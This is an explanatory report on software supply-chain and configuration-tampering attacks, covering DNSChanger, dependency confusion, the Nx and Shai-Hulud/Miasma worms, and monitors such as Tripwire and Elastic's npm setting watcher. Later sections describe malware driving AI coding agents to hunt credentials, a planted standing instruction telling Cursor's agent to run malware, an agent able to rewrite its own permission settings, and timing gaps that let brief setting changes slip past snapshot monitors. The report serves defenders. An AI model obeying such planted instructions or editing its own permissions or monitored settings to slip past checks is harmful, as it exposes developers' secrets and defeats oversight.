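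People disagreed about whether the servers should have run for so long. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos told Ortutay that an earlier shutdown would have been better because it would have made people clean up their computers. For a similar reason, Vixie opposed permanent substitute servers at the providers, but he accepted temporary ones if a provider used them to cut customers off in small batches so that they would call for help. But if the servers had been shut down immediately, hundreds of thousands of people would have been phoning their providers in the same week, because they could not open any website to look up how to repair the setting.

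The quarantine that Çetin and colleagues studied avoids this problem because it interrupts normal browsing but leaves the repair tools within reach. Andrew Fried, who built the American test page with Vixie, wrote in *DNS Changer items* (2012) that the DNSChanger cleanup team had considered similar measures, either sending every query to a warning page or causing short random blackouts, but that both would have gone beyond the court's order. He hoped the next operation would plan for such measures.

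Kaeo warned that anyone who later managed to divert traffic for the six address blocks would have a ready supply of victims, and might do worse than sell advertising. The DNS settings would have sent queries to whoever controlled those addresses, as they had to the original criminal and then to ISC.

The legal case took much longer than the cleanup. Vladimir Tsastsin, the group's leading defendant, pleaded guilty in July 2015 and was sentenced to 87 months in April 2016 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Estonian Cybercriminal Sentenced For Infecting 4 Million Computers In 100 Countries*). Four others received between 40 and 48 months, and a fifth was sentenced to time served. The Russian defendant was still at large.

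### OSX/Dok: a proxy and a root together

Pointing a computer to a false DNS resolver does not by itself get past a browser's certificate check. This mattered little to DNSChanger's operators, because they mostly wanted clicks and much of the web was unencrypted at the time. OSX/Dok, Mac malware that the security company Check Point reported in April 2017, got past the check by changing two settings at once.

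Dok arrived by email, mainly in Europe. It had a valid signature from an Apple developer account, so macOS let it open. It then displayed a false update notice and pressed the user for an administrator's password. With that password, it added a root certificate to the Mac and changed the network settings to send web traffic through a proxy the attackers controlled. As with Superfish, they could then read or alter encrypted traffic without any warning from the browser. According to Check Point, the malware deleted itself when it had finished, so a later search for the program could find nothing even though the certificate and proxy settings were still in place.

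Apple revoked the developer certificate and updated macOS's built-in malware protection. Revocation stops new victims from opening the program, but it does not restore the proxy settings or remove the root certificate on a Mac that Dok has already changed. That July, Check Point reported that the attackers were replacing revoked developer certificates with new ones and imitating the websites of Swiss banks. A coding agent with administrator rights could make similar edits, and Claude Code has a rule about rewritten resolver and proxy settings.

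The outside check that worked well for DNSChanger was of little use against Dok, which sent its traffic through the Tor anonymity network. Tor hides where a server is, so providers had no short list of addresses to match against their customers' traffic, and the police had no obvious servers to replace. A bank might have noticed connections arriving from an unexpected place. Otherwise the evidence was on the Mac itself, in a proxy setting and a root certificate that its owner had no reason to look at.

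## Package registries and command search paths: PyTorch-nightly and Nx

In December 2022, people who installed a test version of PyTorch, an open-source framework for machine learning, received a malicious package from PyPI, the public Python registry, instead of the real one, which PyTorch's developers hosted themselves. The settings on those people's computers, which nobody had altered, named two legitimate registries, and the installer took the package from the wrong one. In August 2025, users of the build tool Nx downloaded from the right registry, but the download edited files that run whenever a terminal opens.

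### When two registries offer the same name

pip, the standard installer for Python, uses PyPI by default, and users can add further registries, which Python developers call indexes. Sarahan (2024), in *PEP 766*, a draft document on how installers treat multiple indexes, gives ordinary reasons for running one. PyPI limits file sizes, for example, some projects need separate builds for different graphics chips, and companies share packages internally. Most of these users still want PyPI for everything else.

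Two registries can use the same name for unrelated packages. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) describes how pip chooses between them. Pip lists the files that all the configured registries offer under that name and discards any that don't match a recorded hash or don't suit the computer. It then picks the best remaining match, generally the one with the highest version number, whichever registry it came from. If a stranger publishes a package on PyPI with the same name as a company's internal package and a higher version number, pip may install the stranger's package at that company.

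This technique is called dependency confusion. The researcher Alex Birsan gave the main public warning in February 2021, after it had worked against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organizations, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). Package managers responded with new settings, such as npm's option to tie a named group of packages to one registry, and many companies now route all downloads through an internal server. These defenses are all configuration, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out, and nothing in the package itself shows which registry it should come from. An edit to the configuration can therefore remove the protection.

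uv, a newer Python installer, goes through the registries in order and by default considers only the first one that has a package of that name. A company that lists its own registry first gets its own package, even if PyPI offers a higher version number. The drawback is that uv may install an old version when a newer one is available further down the list. The order of the list also becomes a setting worth protecting. Sarahan recommends that installers of this kind stop with an error if a preferred registry is unreachable, because otherwise an outage would send requests to a less trusted one. pip prints a warning and carries on with the registries it can reach.

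uv's developers call pip's method "unsafe-best-match". Sarahan thinks this is unfair to pip, whose method works well when all the registries are equally trustworthy, as mirrors usually are. The danger comes from adding a registry where strangers can publish to one where they can't, and PyTorch's users had that combination.

### Six days of torchtriton

In late 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds, which let people try unreleased code, depended on a package called torchtriton that PyTorch hosted on its own index. Somebody registered the name, which was still free on PyPI, and uploaded a malicious package. SecurityWeek's *Malware Delivered to PyTorch Users in Supply Chain Attack*, citing PyTorch's announcement, reported that people who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux between December 25 and 30 were at risk. The stable release was not affected.

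The torchtriton attacker only needed a package name that PyTorch had left unclaimed on PyPI. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), which classifies such incidents, found that the attacker had compromised neither PyTorch's source code nor its build systems. Some press reports suggested a break-in by saying that attackers had compromised torchtriton on PyPI.

According to Stufft, pip gives no registry precedence. Sarahan notes that a build on another server can outrank PyPI's if its version carries an extra label that PyPI forbids. In the PyTorch attack, pip presumably chose the malicious package on PyPI because it had a higher version number. PyTorch's explanation that "the PyPI index takes precedence", quoted in Edge Infrastructure Review's *Machine learning framework PyTorch faces supply chain attack over the holiday season*, describes that outcome rather than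 a rule of pip's.

The malicious code ran when a program loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so installing it was not enough to lose data. The code collected the user name, the computer's name servers and the environment variables, which often contain passwords and access tokens. It also took up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and the contents of the folder that normally holds SSH keys, which people use to log in to other machines. According to iTnews' *Python's PyPI registry suffers another supply-chain attack*, the code sent all this out through encrypted DNS queries.

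Edge Infrastructure Review put the number of downloads at 2,386 but did not say who had counted them. iTnews, citing the security company Snyk, gave an average of just over 2,700 a week, which must be based on little data if the package had been on PyPI for only a few days. Neither figure gives the number of victims, since one person can download a package several times and many people probably never loaded it. Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* reported that the uploader claimed to be a researcher investigating dependency confusion who had not meant to steal anything, but demonstrating the problem does not require copying people's login keys.

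PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package under that name on PyPI so that nobody else could take it. They also removed the nightly builds that relied on the old name, told users to uninstall them, and asked PyPI to delete the malicious package and give them its name. These steps protected only that one dependency, because pip still chose between registries the same way. Any other project with a dependency whose name was unclaimed on PyPI was as exposed as PyTorch had been.

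Stufft proposed a general remedy two months later. If pip found the same name in several online registries, it would stop with an error unless the registries had declared that they offered the same project or the user had chosen one of them for that package. A mirror could declare this by itself, but if a project published in several registries, each would have to declare the others. Under this rule, the attacker who registered torchtriton could have blocked installations but not replaced the package. Because blocked users would need a way to install the package, Stufft recommends a setting that specifies which registry it comes from. As of February 2026 the proposal was only provisionally accepted. Acceptance becomes final once PyPI, a second registry and pip have all implemented it.

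The change happened on PyPI, so a snapshot of a victim's settings would have shown nothing wrong. To notice it, someone had to check where the installed copy of torchtriton had come from. Sarahan wants pip to record which registry supplied each package and make that record available to other tools.

### Project, user and machine settings

An installer must also determine which settings file takes precedence before it can contact any registry. pip, like npm, gives precedence to the file with the narrowest scope. According to pip's *Configuration* page, settings for one Python environment override the user's, and the user's override those for the whole machine. Environment variables override all the files, and command-line options override both.

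With both tools, a mirror set in the machine-wide file is only a default, so a project can download from somewhere else while that file stays correct. The download source can even differ between two commands in the same folder, because npm does not read the project file when it installs a tool for the whole computer. A monitor that reads a single file can therefore miss a change. It has to check the value that results from all the configuration levels together, for the specific folder and command.

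npm's project file usually sits in the repository, so a person who downloads someone else's project may download a registry setting with it. pip's narrowest level belongs to an environment on one computer and does not normally travel this way, but a project's setup instructions can still tell the reader to use another registry. When Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, gave coding agents projects to set up, the agents usually caught obviously misspelled package names but almost always accepted untrusted registries.

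Automated checks can have the same weakness. BoostSecurity's *NPM Probe*, part of a configuration scanner, reads npm's project and user configuration files. It reports an unencrypted registry address, or a setting that turns off certificate checks, as a high-severity problem. But its listed checks do not compare the registry with an approved list, so an attacker's server with ordinary encryption would pass.

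### pnpm stops trusting some project settings

pnpm, another package manager for JavaScript, reads settings files in npm's format. In June 2026 its maintainers began to treat some settings differently depending on which file they came from.

The reason was a flaw in how pnpm handled placeholders in settings files. A placeholder stands for an environment variable, so a team can share a settings file without writing a secret token into it. pnpm used to fill in these placeholders even in a repository that the user had just downloaded from a stranger. Kochan, pnpm's lead maintainer, explained in *Why pnpm no longer expands environment variables in a repository's .npmrc* that a malicious repository could therefore name its own server as the registry and have pnpm send the user's secrets there. pnpm sent the secrets while it was still working out which packages to fetch, so blocking the packages'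 install scripts did not prevent the leak. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.5 out of 10, in *CVE-2026-55180* (2026).

Since versions 10.34.2 and 11.5.3, pnpm no longer fills in placeholders in a project's .npmrc file for registry addresses, proxy addresses or credentials such as tokens, passwords and client certificates. It applies the same restriction to registry addresses in pnpm-workspace.yaml, its own project file. Placeholders still work in the user's own settings file, in the global configuration, on the command line and in settings from the environment. Kochan reasons that a repository's author controls its files, while the user controls the other places. The maintainers also stopped repositories from choosing which file pnpm reads as the user's settings file, because a repository could have used that choice to get around the restriction.

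The restriction protects secrets, but a repository can still redirect downloads if the project's file contains a registry address written out in full. The project's .npmrc also overrides the user's files for login and certificate settings, according to pnpm's *Authentication Settings*, as of November 2026. The maintainers placed a stricter limit on the setting that names a program pnpm runs to obtain a token. pnpm reads that setting only from user-level files, because a downloaded project could otherwise make pnpm run any program on the computer.

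At first pnpm ignored a forbidden placeholder and printed a warning. For registry addresses it now stops the command, because ignoring the line would make pnpm fetch packages from another registry. At a company with internal packages, that fallback could itself lead to dependency confusion.

The maintainers had also missed the proxy addresses in pnpm-workspace.yaml, where pnpm still filled in placeholders after it had stopped doing so in .npmrc. Inedo's *PGV-2664638* (2026), a security notice of September 1, describes how a malicious repository could use this to send all of an installation's traffic, along with a secret, through the attacker's proxy. Versions 10.34.5 and 11.11.0 fix the problem. Proxy and registry settings both determine where requests go, so restricting only one leaves much the same vulnerability.

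The June change broke the automated builds of teams that kept placeholders in their repositories. Kochan apologized but defended releasing the change as a minor update, because users of the older version 10 would not otherwise have received the fix. A team can restore the old behavior with one environment variable, which a repository cannot set for itself. pnpm warns people to do this only where they trust every repository they build. npm 11's documentation describes placeholders for all of npm's settings files without making such a distinction.

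### The order of folders in PATH

Order also matters in PATH, the list of folders the system searches for commands. The system stops at the first folder with a matching program, much as uv stops at the first registry that has the package, and it doesn't compare versions. An attacker who wants to replace a tool must either put a matching program in a folder earlier in the list or change the list.

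*Hijack Execution Flow* (2020) describes both methods. It is an entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE. The list of folders searched for commands comes from several places. Windows keeps one part for the machine and another for the user, macOS takes part of it from a folder of path files, and on Linux and macOS a user's shell startup files can add to the list or reorder it. Developers edit those startup files frequently, often while following the instructions for a new tool.

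The entry's documented cases are weaker evidence than its description suggests, because none of the four programs it lists clearly shows an attacker editing a victim's PATH. Two of them, Empire and PowerSploit, are toolkits with modules that find and exploit weaknesses in PATH, which proves that the technique is available but not that anyone used it against a particular victim. The DarkGate malware changed a different environment variable, the one that gives the location of the Windows folder, so that a scheduled cleanup task would start the malware's script. BRICKSTORM checked fixed locations before it ran, which has little to do with search order.

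To prevent such attacks, MITRE recommends keeping programs in folders that ordinary users cannot write to, allowing only approved software to run, and calling important programs by their full path, which skips the search. Write protection is hard to apply to developers because they install many tools in their own home folders, and a coding agent normally has the developer's permissions.

MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Hijack Execution Flow* (2025) advises defenders to look for an edit to shell startup files, or to the corresponding Windows settings, followed by a program running from an unexpected folder. On Windows, they should pay particular attention to programs named after well-known system tools. Defenders can list folders they consider safe to reduce false alarms, and on Windows they also set the maximum time between the two events. This limit is hard to choose because a changed PATH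 stays in force until somebody edits it again. A one-hour window would miss a command that the user first types the following week, while a long window would link many unrelated edits and programs.

### Nx and the shell startup files

The Nx attacker had stolen the token that Nx's maintainers used to publish on npm, so the malicious versions appeared under the real name in the real registry. The attack did not depend on changing anyone's registry setting or PATH, though it did edit the startup files where developers usually set PATH.

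Nx had about six million installs a week at the time. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV, an open database of software flaws, as *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), traces the theft to a faulty automated check in the project's GitHub repository. Someone pointed out the fault on X within hours after it was introduced on August 21, and the maintainers removed the check the next day. But older branches still contained it, and on August 24 the attacker used it to obtain the token.

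The first malicious versions appeared at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time on August 26. A script that ran during installation searched the computer for credentials, tried to use any AI tools it found there, such as Claude and Gemini, to help with the search, and posted the results in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also added a shutdown command to .bashrc and .zshrc, the startup files of two common shells. A victim who opened a new terminal would be asked for a password, and the computer would shut down as soon as they entered it.

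Some victims had no Nx project. Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor, installed the newest version of Nx to check its version number, so people with the extension could run the malicious script just by opening their editor.

Users were the first to notice the malicious Nx packages. One opened an issue on GitHub at 8:30 p.m., two hours after the first release, but no maintainer saw it until 9:58 p.m. By then another user had reported the packages to npm, which removed most of them at 10:44 p.m. Strumpflohner (2025) writes in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's review of the incident, that the packages were live for four hours before they were all removed. That is true of nx itself, but according to the advisory, malicious versions of two related packages remained available until 6:20 the next morning, nearly 12 hours after their release.

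Strumpflohner also says that the team detected the attack because the packages lacked provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. By the advisory's timeline, however, the users' reports came first. The missing provenance still showed the maintainers that the packages had not come from their own build system. It did not protect users beforehand, because npm also installs packages that lack provenance.

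Removing Nx did not undo the edits to .bashrc and .zshrc. The advisory's instructions were to update the package, clear download caches, replace passwords and tokens, and check both files for unfamiliar lines. A victim who only updated Nx and cleared the caches would still have had a terminal that tried to shut down the computer. Similarly, owners of Superfish laptops could uninstall the program and still have its root certificate. The shutdown attempts made the leftover line easy to notice, but the terminal would have opened normally if the line had instead added a folder to the front of PATH.

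A monitor that followed MITRE's advice would have recorded the edit to .bashrc, but it probably wouldn't have raised an alarm, because the added line ran an ordinary system program from its usual folder. Alerting on every edit to .bashrc would have caught the change, but it would also have raised an alarm whenever a developer or an installer changed the file.

The Nx maintainers focused on preventing another malicious release. They replaced long-lived publishing tokens with npm's trusted publishing, which ties each release to a particular repository and build process. They also now approve every release by hand with a second authentication factor. Nx and Nx Console also check the provenance of the newest version of Nx before they run it.

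## Watching a settings file for changes: from Tripwire to Elastic's npm monitor

Tripwire, a free tool from Purdue University first released in November 1992, records a fingerprint of each important file on a computer, computes the fingerprints again later, and lists the files whose fingerprints have changed. This method is called file integrity monitoring. Kim and Spafford (1993) explain in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* that they wrote the tool after a series of internet break-ins, because administrators could not find all the back doors the intruders had left.

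### How Tripwire compares files

An administrator first lists the files and folders to watch. For each file, Tripwire computes a hash of the contents and stores it in a database along with details such as the owner, permissions and size. On later runs, usually once a day, it repeats the process and reports any added, deleted or changed files. A hash shows only that the contents are different, while full copies would have shown exactly what changed but could have doubled the disk space in use.

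Short fingerprints are easy to forge. On a workstation of the time, it took 0.42 seconds to find an altered version of the Unix login program with the same length and 16-bit checksum as the original. Matching a 32-bit checksum took four hours. Kim and Spafford found no two identical 128-bit fingerprints among 254,686 files, and several weeks of searching on 130 workstations produced no forgery.

The database needs protection too, because an intruder who can edit it can replace a file's old fingerprint with the new one, and the next comparison will show no mismatch. Kim and Spafford recommended keeping it on read-only media or on a server with tightly controlled logins. Because an intruder could also tamper with the database during an update, Tripwire's documentation suggested shutting other users out of the machine first. Tripwire did not encrypt the database, because someone would have had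 to type in a key for every nightly run.

Even a well-protected database is misleading if the machine was already compromised when the administrator created it. *Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) describes a site whose administrators built their database from a machine they believed was clean, and later learned that it was the first one the intruders had attacked. A database made on a new Lenovo laptop in late 2014 could have had the same problem, because the Superfish root certificate came preinstalled.

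### Most changes are harmless

Files often change for ordinary reasons, so Tripwire lets administrators choose which changes to ignore. For example, a log file can grow without causing an alert, but a change in its owner still appears in the report. Kim and Spafford thought that 300 lines of output per machine per day would be more than even a dedicated administrator could read.

After a legitimate change, someone also has to update the database, or the same file will appear in every later report. For months, Kim and Spafford resisted adding an easy way to do this because they feared it would make administrators careless. Users came to consider it one of the tool's most important features. In the interactive version, Tripwire prompts the user about each changed file separately, so that nobody approves a change without looking at it.

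By February 1994, thousands of sites were using Tripwire, and Kim and Spafford knew of at least seven cases in which it had exposed an intruder. In dozens of other accounts they received, administrators found hundreds of altered programs and then learned that a colleague had changed them without telling anyone. Users chose which stories to send in, so these numbers are not rates, but they suggest that a colleague was more likely than an intruder to have caused an alert. Coding agents also make unannounced changes, many of them legitimate.

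### A line that delays new packages

Elastic's *The security signal log tailing can't see* describes how the company monitors one line in .npmrc, npm's settings file. Elastic Security Labs credits the article to Wieger van der Meulen, a security analyst at the company, and dates it August 7, 2026. Elastic sells the monitoring software described in the article, and the alternative it rejected was mainly another feature of the same product.

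The line sets min-release-age, which makes npm ignore any package version published less than a given number of days ago. Elastic uses seven days, and malicious releases usually disappear from the registry sooner than that. For example, the malicious Nx packages were all gone within 12 hours, so npm would have skipped them on a computer with this setting.

If someone deletes the line, nothing fails, and npm goes back to accepting new versions immediately. There can be a good reason to delete it. Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* explains that the first version of the setting allowed no exceptions for urgent security fixes or for a company's internal packages. A developer or an agent that needs a fix released that morning might remove the line and forget to put it back.

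### Why log tailing missed the deletion

Elastic first tried log tailing, in which a program follows a file and reports new lines as they appear. This works for logs, which grow at the end and rarely lose lines, but npm rewrites .npmrc whenever a setting changes. The file can also contain login tokens for private registries, so Elastic discarded every line except the one that sets the delay. When someone deleted that line, the program detected the change, but the filter discarded all the remaining lines and no report went out. The last report from that computer would continue to show the delay in place indefinitely.

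By default, the program also waited for a file to reach 1,024 bytes before reading it. A typical .npmrc is between 10 and 50 bytes, so Elastic received nothing from such files until it changed this option.

Elastic replaced log tailing with a script of about 40 lines that takes state snapshots, reading the whole file at each interval whether or not it has changed. If a snapshot has no min-release-age line, Elastic's server records the setting as absent. The script went through three versions.

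The first version sent a report only if the file's hash differed from the previous reading. This resembles Tripwire, except that each reading automatically became the baseline for the next. The monitor therefore reported a deleted line only once, and afterwards treated the file without the line as normal.

That version missed deleted files because the script skipped files that did not exist. When someone uses npm's command to remove the only setting in .npmrc, npm deletes the file. The second version therefore sent a single marker when a file it had seen before was gone.

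The third version reports the current state of every existing file every six hours. Elastic made this change because its dashboard counts the computers that have reported the setting within a chosen period, such as the past week. Previously, a computer sent one report when the delay was turned on and then nothing more. After a week it dropped out of the count even though the setting was still there, so adoption seemed to be falling when it wasn't.

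Elastic dropped the marker for deleted files in the third version, reasoning that a deleted file would stop appearing in the results. This brings back some of the earlier uncertainty, because a Mac whose only .npmrc has been deleted looks the same as one that is switched off. Elastic's article describes a missing computer as "genuinely offline" in one place and as a sign of a deleted file in another. If results are still arriving for other settings files on the same Mac, they may show which explanation is right. For immediate alerts, Elastic recommends the version that reports changes.

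### What the monitor covers

By August 2026, several hundred Macs were reporting to Elastic in this way. The company had designed a Windows version but not deployed it. The published evidence that the monitor works is four successful tests on one Mac, and Elastic does not say how many real removals it has found.

Login tokens became a bigger concern once the script read the whole .npmrc file, including any tokens in it. Elastic filters the text on the Mac, keeping only the min-release-age lines, before anything goes over the network. To check this, Elastic put a test token in a file, waited for a reading and searched its database for the token, but did not find it.

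The filter that protects tokens also removes the registry address. If an agent pointed npm at another server but left the delay unchanged, the report would still show the delay as set. The published script also sends a hash of the whole file. That hash would change, but it would also change after a harmless edit, such as a new login token, and nobody could tell from it which line was different.

Elastic reads only the user's file and the machine-wide ones, so a project's own .npmrc, which overrides both, could turn the delay off unnoticed. npm versions before 11.10 ignore the setting, and Elastic found 34 npm versions on one machine, so the delay may not apply to every install even if .npmrc is set correctly.

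### Repairing the line every day

Jamf, a program companies use to manage Macs, writes the seven-day delay back into each user's file and the machine-wide file once a day. A missing line therefore returns within 24 hours, even if nobody reads an alert. Elastic uses the six-hour readings mainly to see missing lines before Jamf restores them, and to find the computers where the line keeps disappearing.

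The daily repair sometimes restores a removed line before the monitor can record that it was missing. If readings are six hours apart, the last one before the repair comes three hours earlier on average, and a line removed in those three hours is back before the next reading. If people remove the line at random times of day, the monitor will miss about one removal in eight.

Kim and Spafford designed Tripwire to report changes without reversing them, following the same principle as COPS, an earlier security tool. Their 1993 paper criticized a newer tool, ATP, which could automatically lock a changed file so that ordinary users could not open it. They worried that such a rule might contain a mistake or fire by accident, and that an attacker might trigger it on purpose to make a system unusable. Elastic's repair is much milder because it only restores one known value, and at worst, most developers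 have to wait for a package.

A mistake in the repair script would still reach every Mac within a day. Elastic mentions that one package manager's documentation and code differ by a factor of about a thousand in the unit they use for this kind of delay. A script based on the documentation could set the wrong delay on every machine, and a monitor that checked for the same value would report no problem. The repair also doesn't remove packages that someone installed while the line was missing.

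### What can happen in six hours

If the computer is on, a lasting change will show up at the next reading, which is three hours away on average and six at most. Short changes usually go undetected. If an agent removes the line, installs a package and restores the line 20 minutes later, the chance that a reading falls within those 20 minutes is one in 18.

Elastic argues that a reading every six hours is frequent enough to track adoption over days and weeks, particularly with a seven-day delay. That is reasonable for measuring adoption, but the delay offers no safety margin once the line that sets it is gone, because npm then accepts a package published a minute ago. The malicious versions of nx itself were available for four hours, so an attack of that length could begin and end between two readings.

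The number of installs in the gap depends on how many people share the setting. A line missing from one developer's file affects only that person's installs. Suppose instead that a team of 20 shares the file, and that each developer, or the developer's agent, installs packages four times in an eight-hour day. The team would then run ten installs an hour, or 30 before the average reading and 60 before the latest possible one. Most of these would probably fetch older versions already listed in a lockfile. If one in ten added or upgraded a package, three to six installs could pick up a new release without the delay.

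Those rates are assumptions, since Elastic has not published install counts. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* covers agent activity in general and reports over 13 million logged events from more than 1,100 machines in about two months, or roughly 200 per machine per day. Most of these can't be installs, because agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands, and a single command can produce several events.

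Elastic could shorten the gap by reading the files more often. At one reading per minute, the monitor would detect a lasting change after 30 seconds on average, but it would send 360 times as many reports, nearly all identical. Frequent checks also caused problems for Tripwire users. Kim and Spafford knew of two large sites that ran every fingerprint check hourly, and one run had not finished when the next began.

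### Event logs and snapshots together

Elastic's 13 million events come from a log of what the Cursor coding agent does. Cursor runs a small script at set points, such as before a shell command or after a file edit, and the script records the action. Unlike a snapshot, this log can show that an agent made an edit, when, and in which session. According to Elastic, it includes the path of the edited file but not the file's contents. An analyst could therefore see that an agent had edited .npmrc, but not necessarily that the edit had removed the delay.

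An event log can also be used to stop an action, which a snapshot taken six hours later cannot do. *Introducing Prempti* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the security project Falco, describes an experimental tool that checks Claude Code's actions before they run. The tool's default rules cover changes that redirect a package registry or the address of an AI service.

Both tools record the action as the agent requests it. If an agent runs a setup script that rewrites .npmrc, the log records that the script ran but may not record the edit. CNCF acknowledges this limit and recommends monitoring the operating system as well. The log also omits edits a developer makes by hand. A snapshot of .npmrc captures the change in all these cases if it is still there when the snapshot is taken, but does not identify who made it. An analyst with both sources can compare two snapshots to narrow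 the change to a six-hour period, then search the event log for that period.

Whoever controls the computer can interfere with either source. A developer with administrator rights can remove Elastic's logging script, and if the script crashes, Cursor keeps running without a record. Elastic therefore treats an active machine whose agent log has stopped receiving entries as a warning sign.

### Tying an agent's credentials to its configuration

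Surapani and colleagues discuss a stricter approach for agents that can install plugins, connect to new tool servers or rewrite their own instructions. The credential an agent uses to log in to other services would be tied to a fingerprint of its configuration, including the model, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the available tools and the agent's memory. If the fingerprint changed, the credential would be invalid until someone authorized the agent again. This is called attestation, and it resembles measured boot, in which a computer records fingerprints of its software as it starts up.

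Two papers from November 2026 describe parts of such a system. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions just before the agent runs, and refuses to start it if anything differs. The check exists only in a simulation. It happens once, when a request first arrives, and does not cover the computer the agent runs on. An agent that passed the check and then added a root certificate would keep its approval.

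*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes keeping an agent's keys in secure hardware and revoking its credential if a later check fails. The full system does not exist yet. On a laptop, the hardware would protect the keys but would not isolate or verify the rest of the software. The program that runs the agent would report edits to local files, and the system would label those records with their source because they are not independent evidence.

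So neither design would detect a change to .npmrc unless someone added that file to the fingerprint. Adding every setting that matters would bring back Tripwire's problem with routine changes. Correcting a typo in a system prompt changes its hash, just as adding a dangerous instruction does, and an agent's memory may change with every task. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who have to reauthorize an agent too often will start granting broad, lasting approvals. They also leave open how to fingerprint natural-language text by its meaning.

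It is also unclear who should vouch for the approved configuration. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent's operator writes its Agent Card, a public description of what the agent can do, and that no third party confirms it. Even a verified configuration would not fully determine what an agent does, because the same prompt can lead to different actions.

Revoking a credential affects only services that require one. npm can download public packages without a login, so an agent that had pointed npm at the wrong server could keep installing packages from it after losing all its credentials.

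## Malware that writes to coding agents' settings files

Between April and August 2026, successive versions of a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next, spread through npm packages and GitHub repositories. The worm stole passwords and access tokens, and it added entries to the settings of coding agents and code editors so that opening an affected project could restart the worm. On June 5 the security company SafeDep published a list of 123 affected repositories, and 86 of them still contained the malware six days later, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*.

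### What an agent's settings file controls

A coding agent's settings file can name programs to run, whereas editor settings were once mostly preferences such as font size and indentation. Some entries are hooks, commands that the agent program runs at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Tenable, a security company, notes that developers use hooks for ordinary jobs like preparing an environment or checking tool versions. Other entries name tool servers, which give the agent extra abilities through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A local tool server is a program that the agent starts automatically on the developer's computer.

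The file can also set environment variables, including PATH, and the address where the agent sends requests to its AI model. Those requests contain the user's instructions and code, and often an access key, so if malware changes the address, whoever runs the new server receives all of it.

Settings files also hold a coding agent's permissions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's settings files can set the permission mode in which a session starts, and the program enforces the permission rules whatever instructions the model receives. An agent that can edit those rules can therefore remove its own limits. In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, that had let the agent write its own approval setting.

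Hooks and tool servers start without any decision by the AI model. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran a project's own programs before anyone typed a prompt. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent this, because the model never receives a request.

Like npm's project file, many of these settings files sit in the shared repository, so anyone who can change the repository can change what runs on other developers' computers. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* calls such a file "an execution primitive, not metadata" and argues that reviewers should look for entries that run code in every project change.

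### The waves of 2026

The original Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm in September 2025. On April 29, 2026, a version called Mini Shai-Hulud appeared in four packages that developers use to build software for SAP's business systems. Together, the packages had about 570,000 downloads a week. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the worm used stolen GitHub tokens to add files to victims' repositories, including settings for Claude Code. It listed "claude" as the author of these changes and described them as dependency updates, so they could pass for an agent's routine work.

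The Mini Shai-Hulud worm wrote to as many as 50 branches, or parallel versions, of each repository, according to OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious software. Part of its method came from an earlier campaign that abused the VS Code editor's automatic tasks and had already been active in more than 1,900 public repositories. The worm added a hook for Claude Code, so it could also reach developers who never opened the project in VS Code.

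Security companies reported entries of this kind in at least five waves:

| Start of wave (2026) | Extent | Tools whose settings the worm changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 29 | 4 packages | Claude Code, VS Code |
| May 19 | 323 packages | Claude Code, VS Code |
| June 1 | At least 32 packages | Claude Code, VS Code |
| June 3 | 57 packages and 123 repositories | Claude Code, VS Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor |
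| August 4 | More than 400 packages | Claude Code, VS Code |

On May 11, another wave began that reached 169 npm packages in a day. The worm's full source code appeared on GitHub on May 12, and Unit 42 warns that later waves may therefore come from other people. A week later, an attacker used one maintainer's npm account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* reports that the malware then wrote a startup hook for Claude Code and a task for VS Code.

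The June waves came from a variant called Miasma, which first appeared in packages published under a Red Hat name. Two days later, it also spread without packages. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes how the attacker put the malware directly into source code repositories, including five belonging to the developer icflorescu within 49 seconds. The malware added startup hooks for Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. For Cursor, it added a standing instruction telling the agent to run the malware, which the model could in principle refuse, unlike a hook. Miasma used victims' AI tools to launch itself, whereas the Nx malware of August 2025 had used them to search for credentials.

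On June 5, GitHub disabled 73 repositories belonging to four Microsoft organizations. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* treats all 73 as infected. The true number may be lower, because Microsoft said only that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*. OpenSourceMalware reported that the shutdown also broke other people's builds, because one of the disabled repositories held a component that their build systems fetch each time they run.

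The August wave, which some researchers call ChainDrop, was the largest by number of malicious versions. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions in under four hours. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) lists counts from three other security companies, ranging from 1,381 to 2,234 versions. The counts differ partly because npm was removing versions while the companies were still counting. SafeDep's total, the highest, included 550 versions that npm had already removed.

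WorkOS, which sells login software, says the planted entries ran the malware from either Claude Code or VS Code. Unit 42 traced the files and found that only the VS Code entry worked. Each entry pointed to a script in the other tool's folder, apparently to make both look less suspicious. The Claude Code entry failed because the script it started looked for the main program in a folder where the worm had never put it. The attackers could easily fix that mistake in another version.

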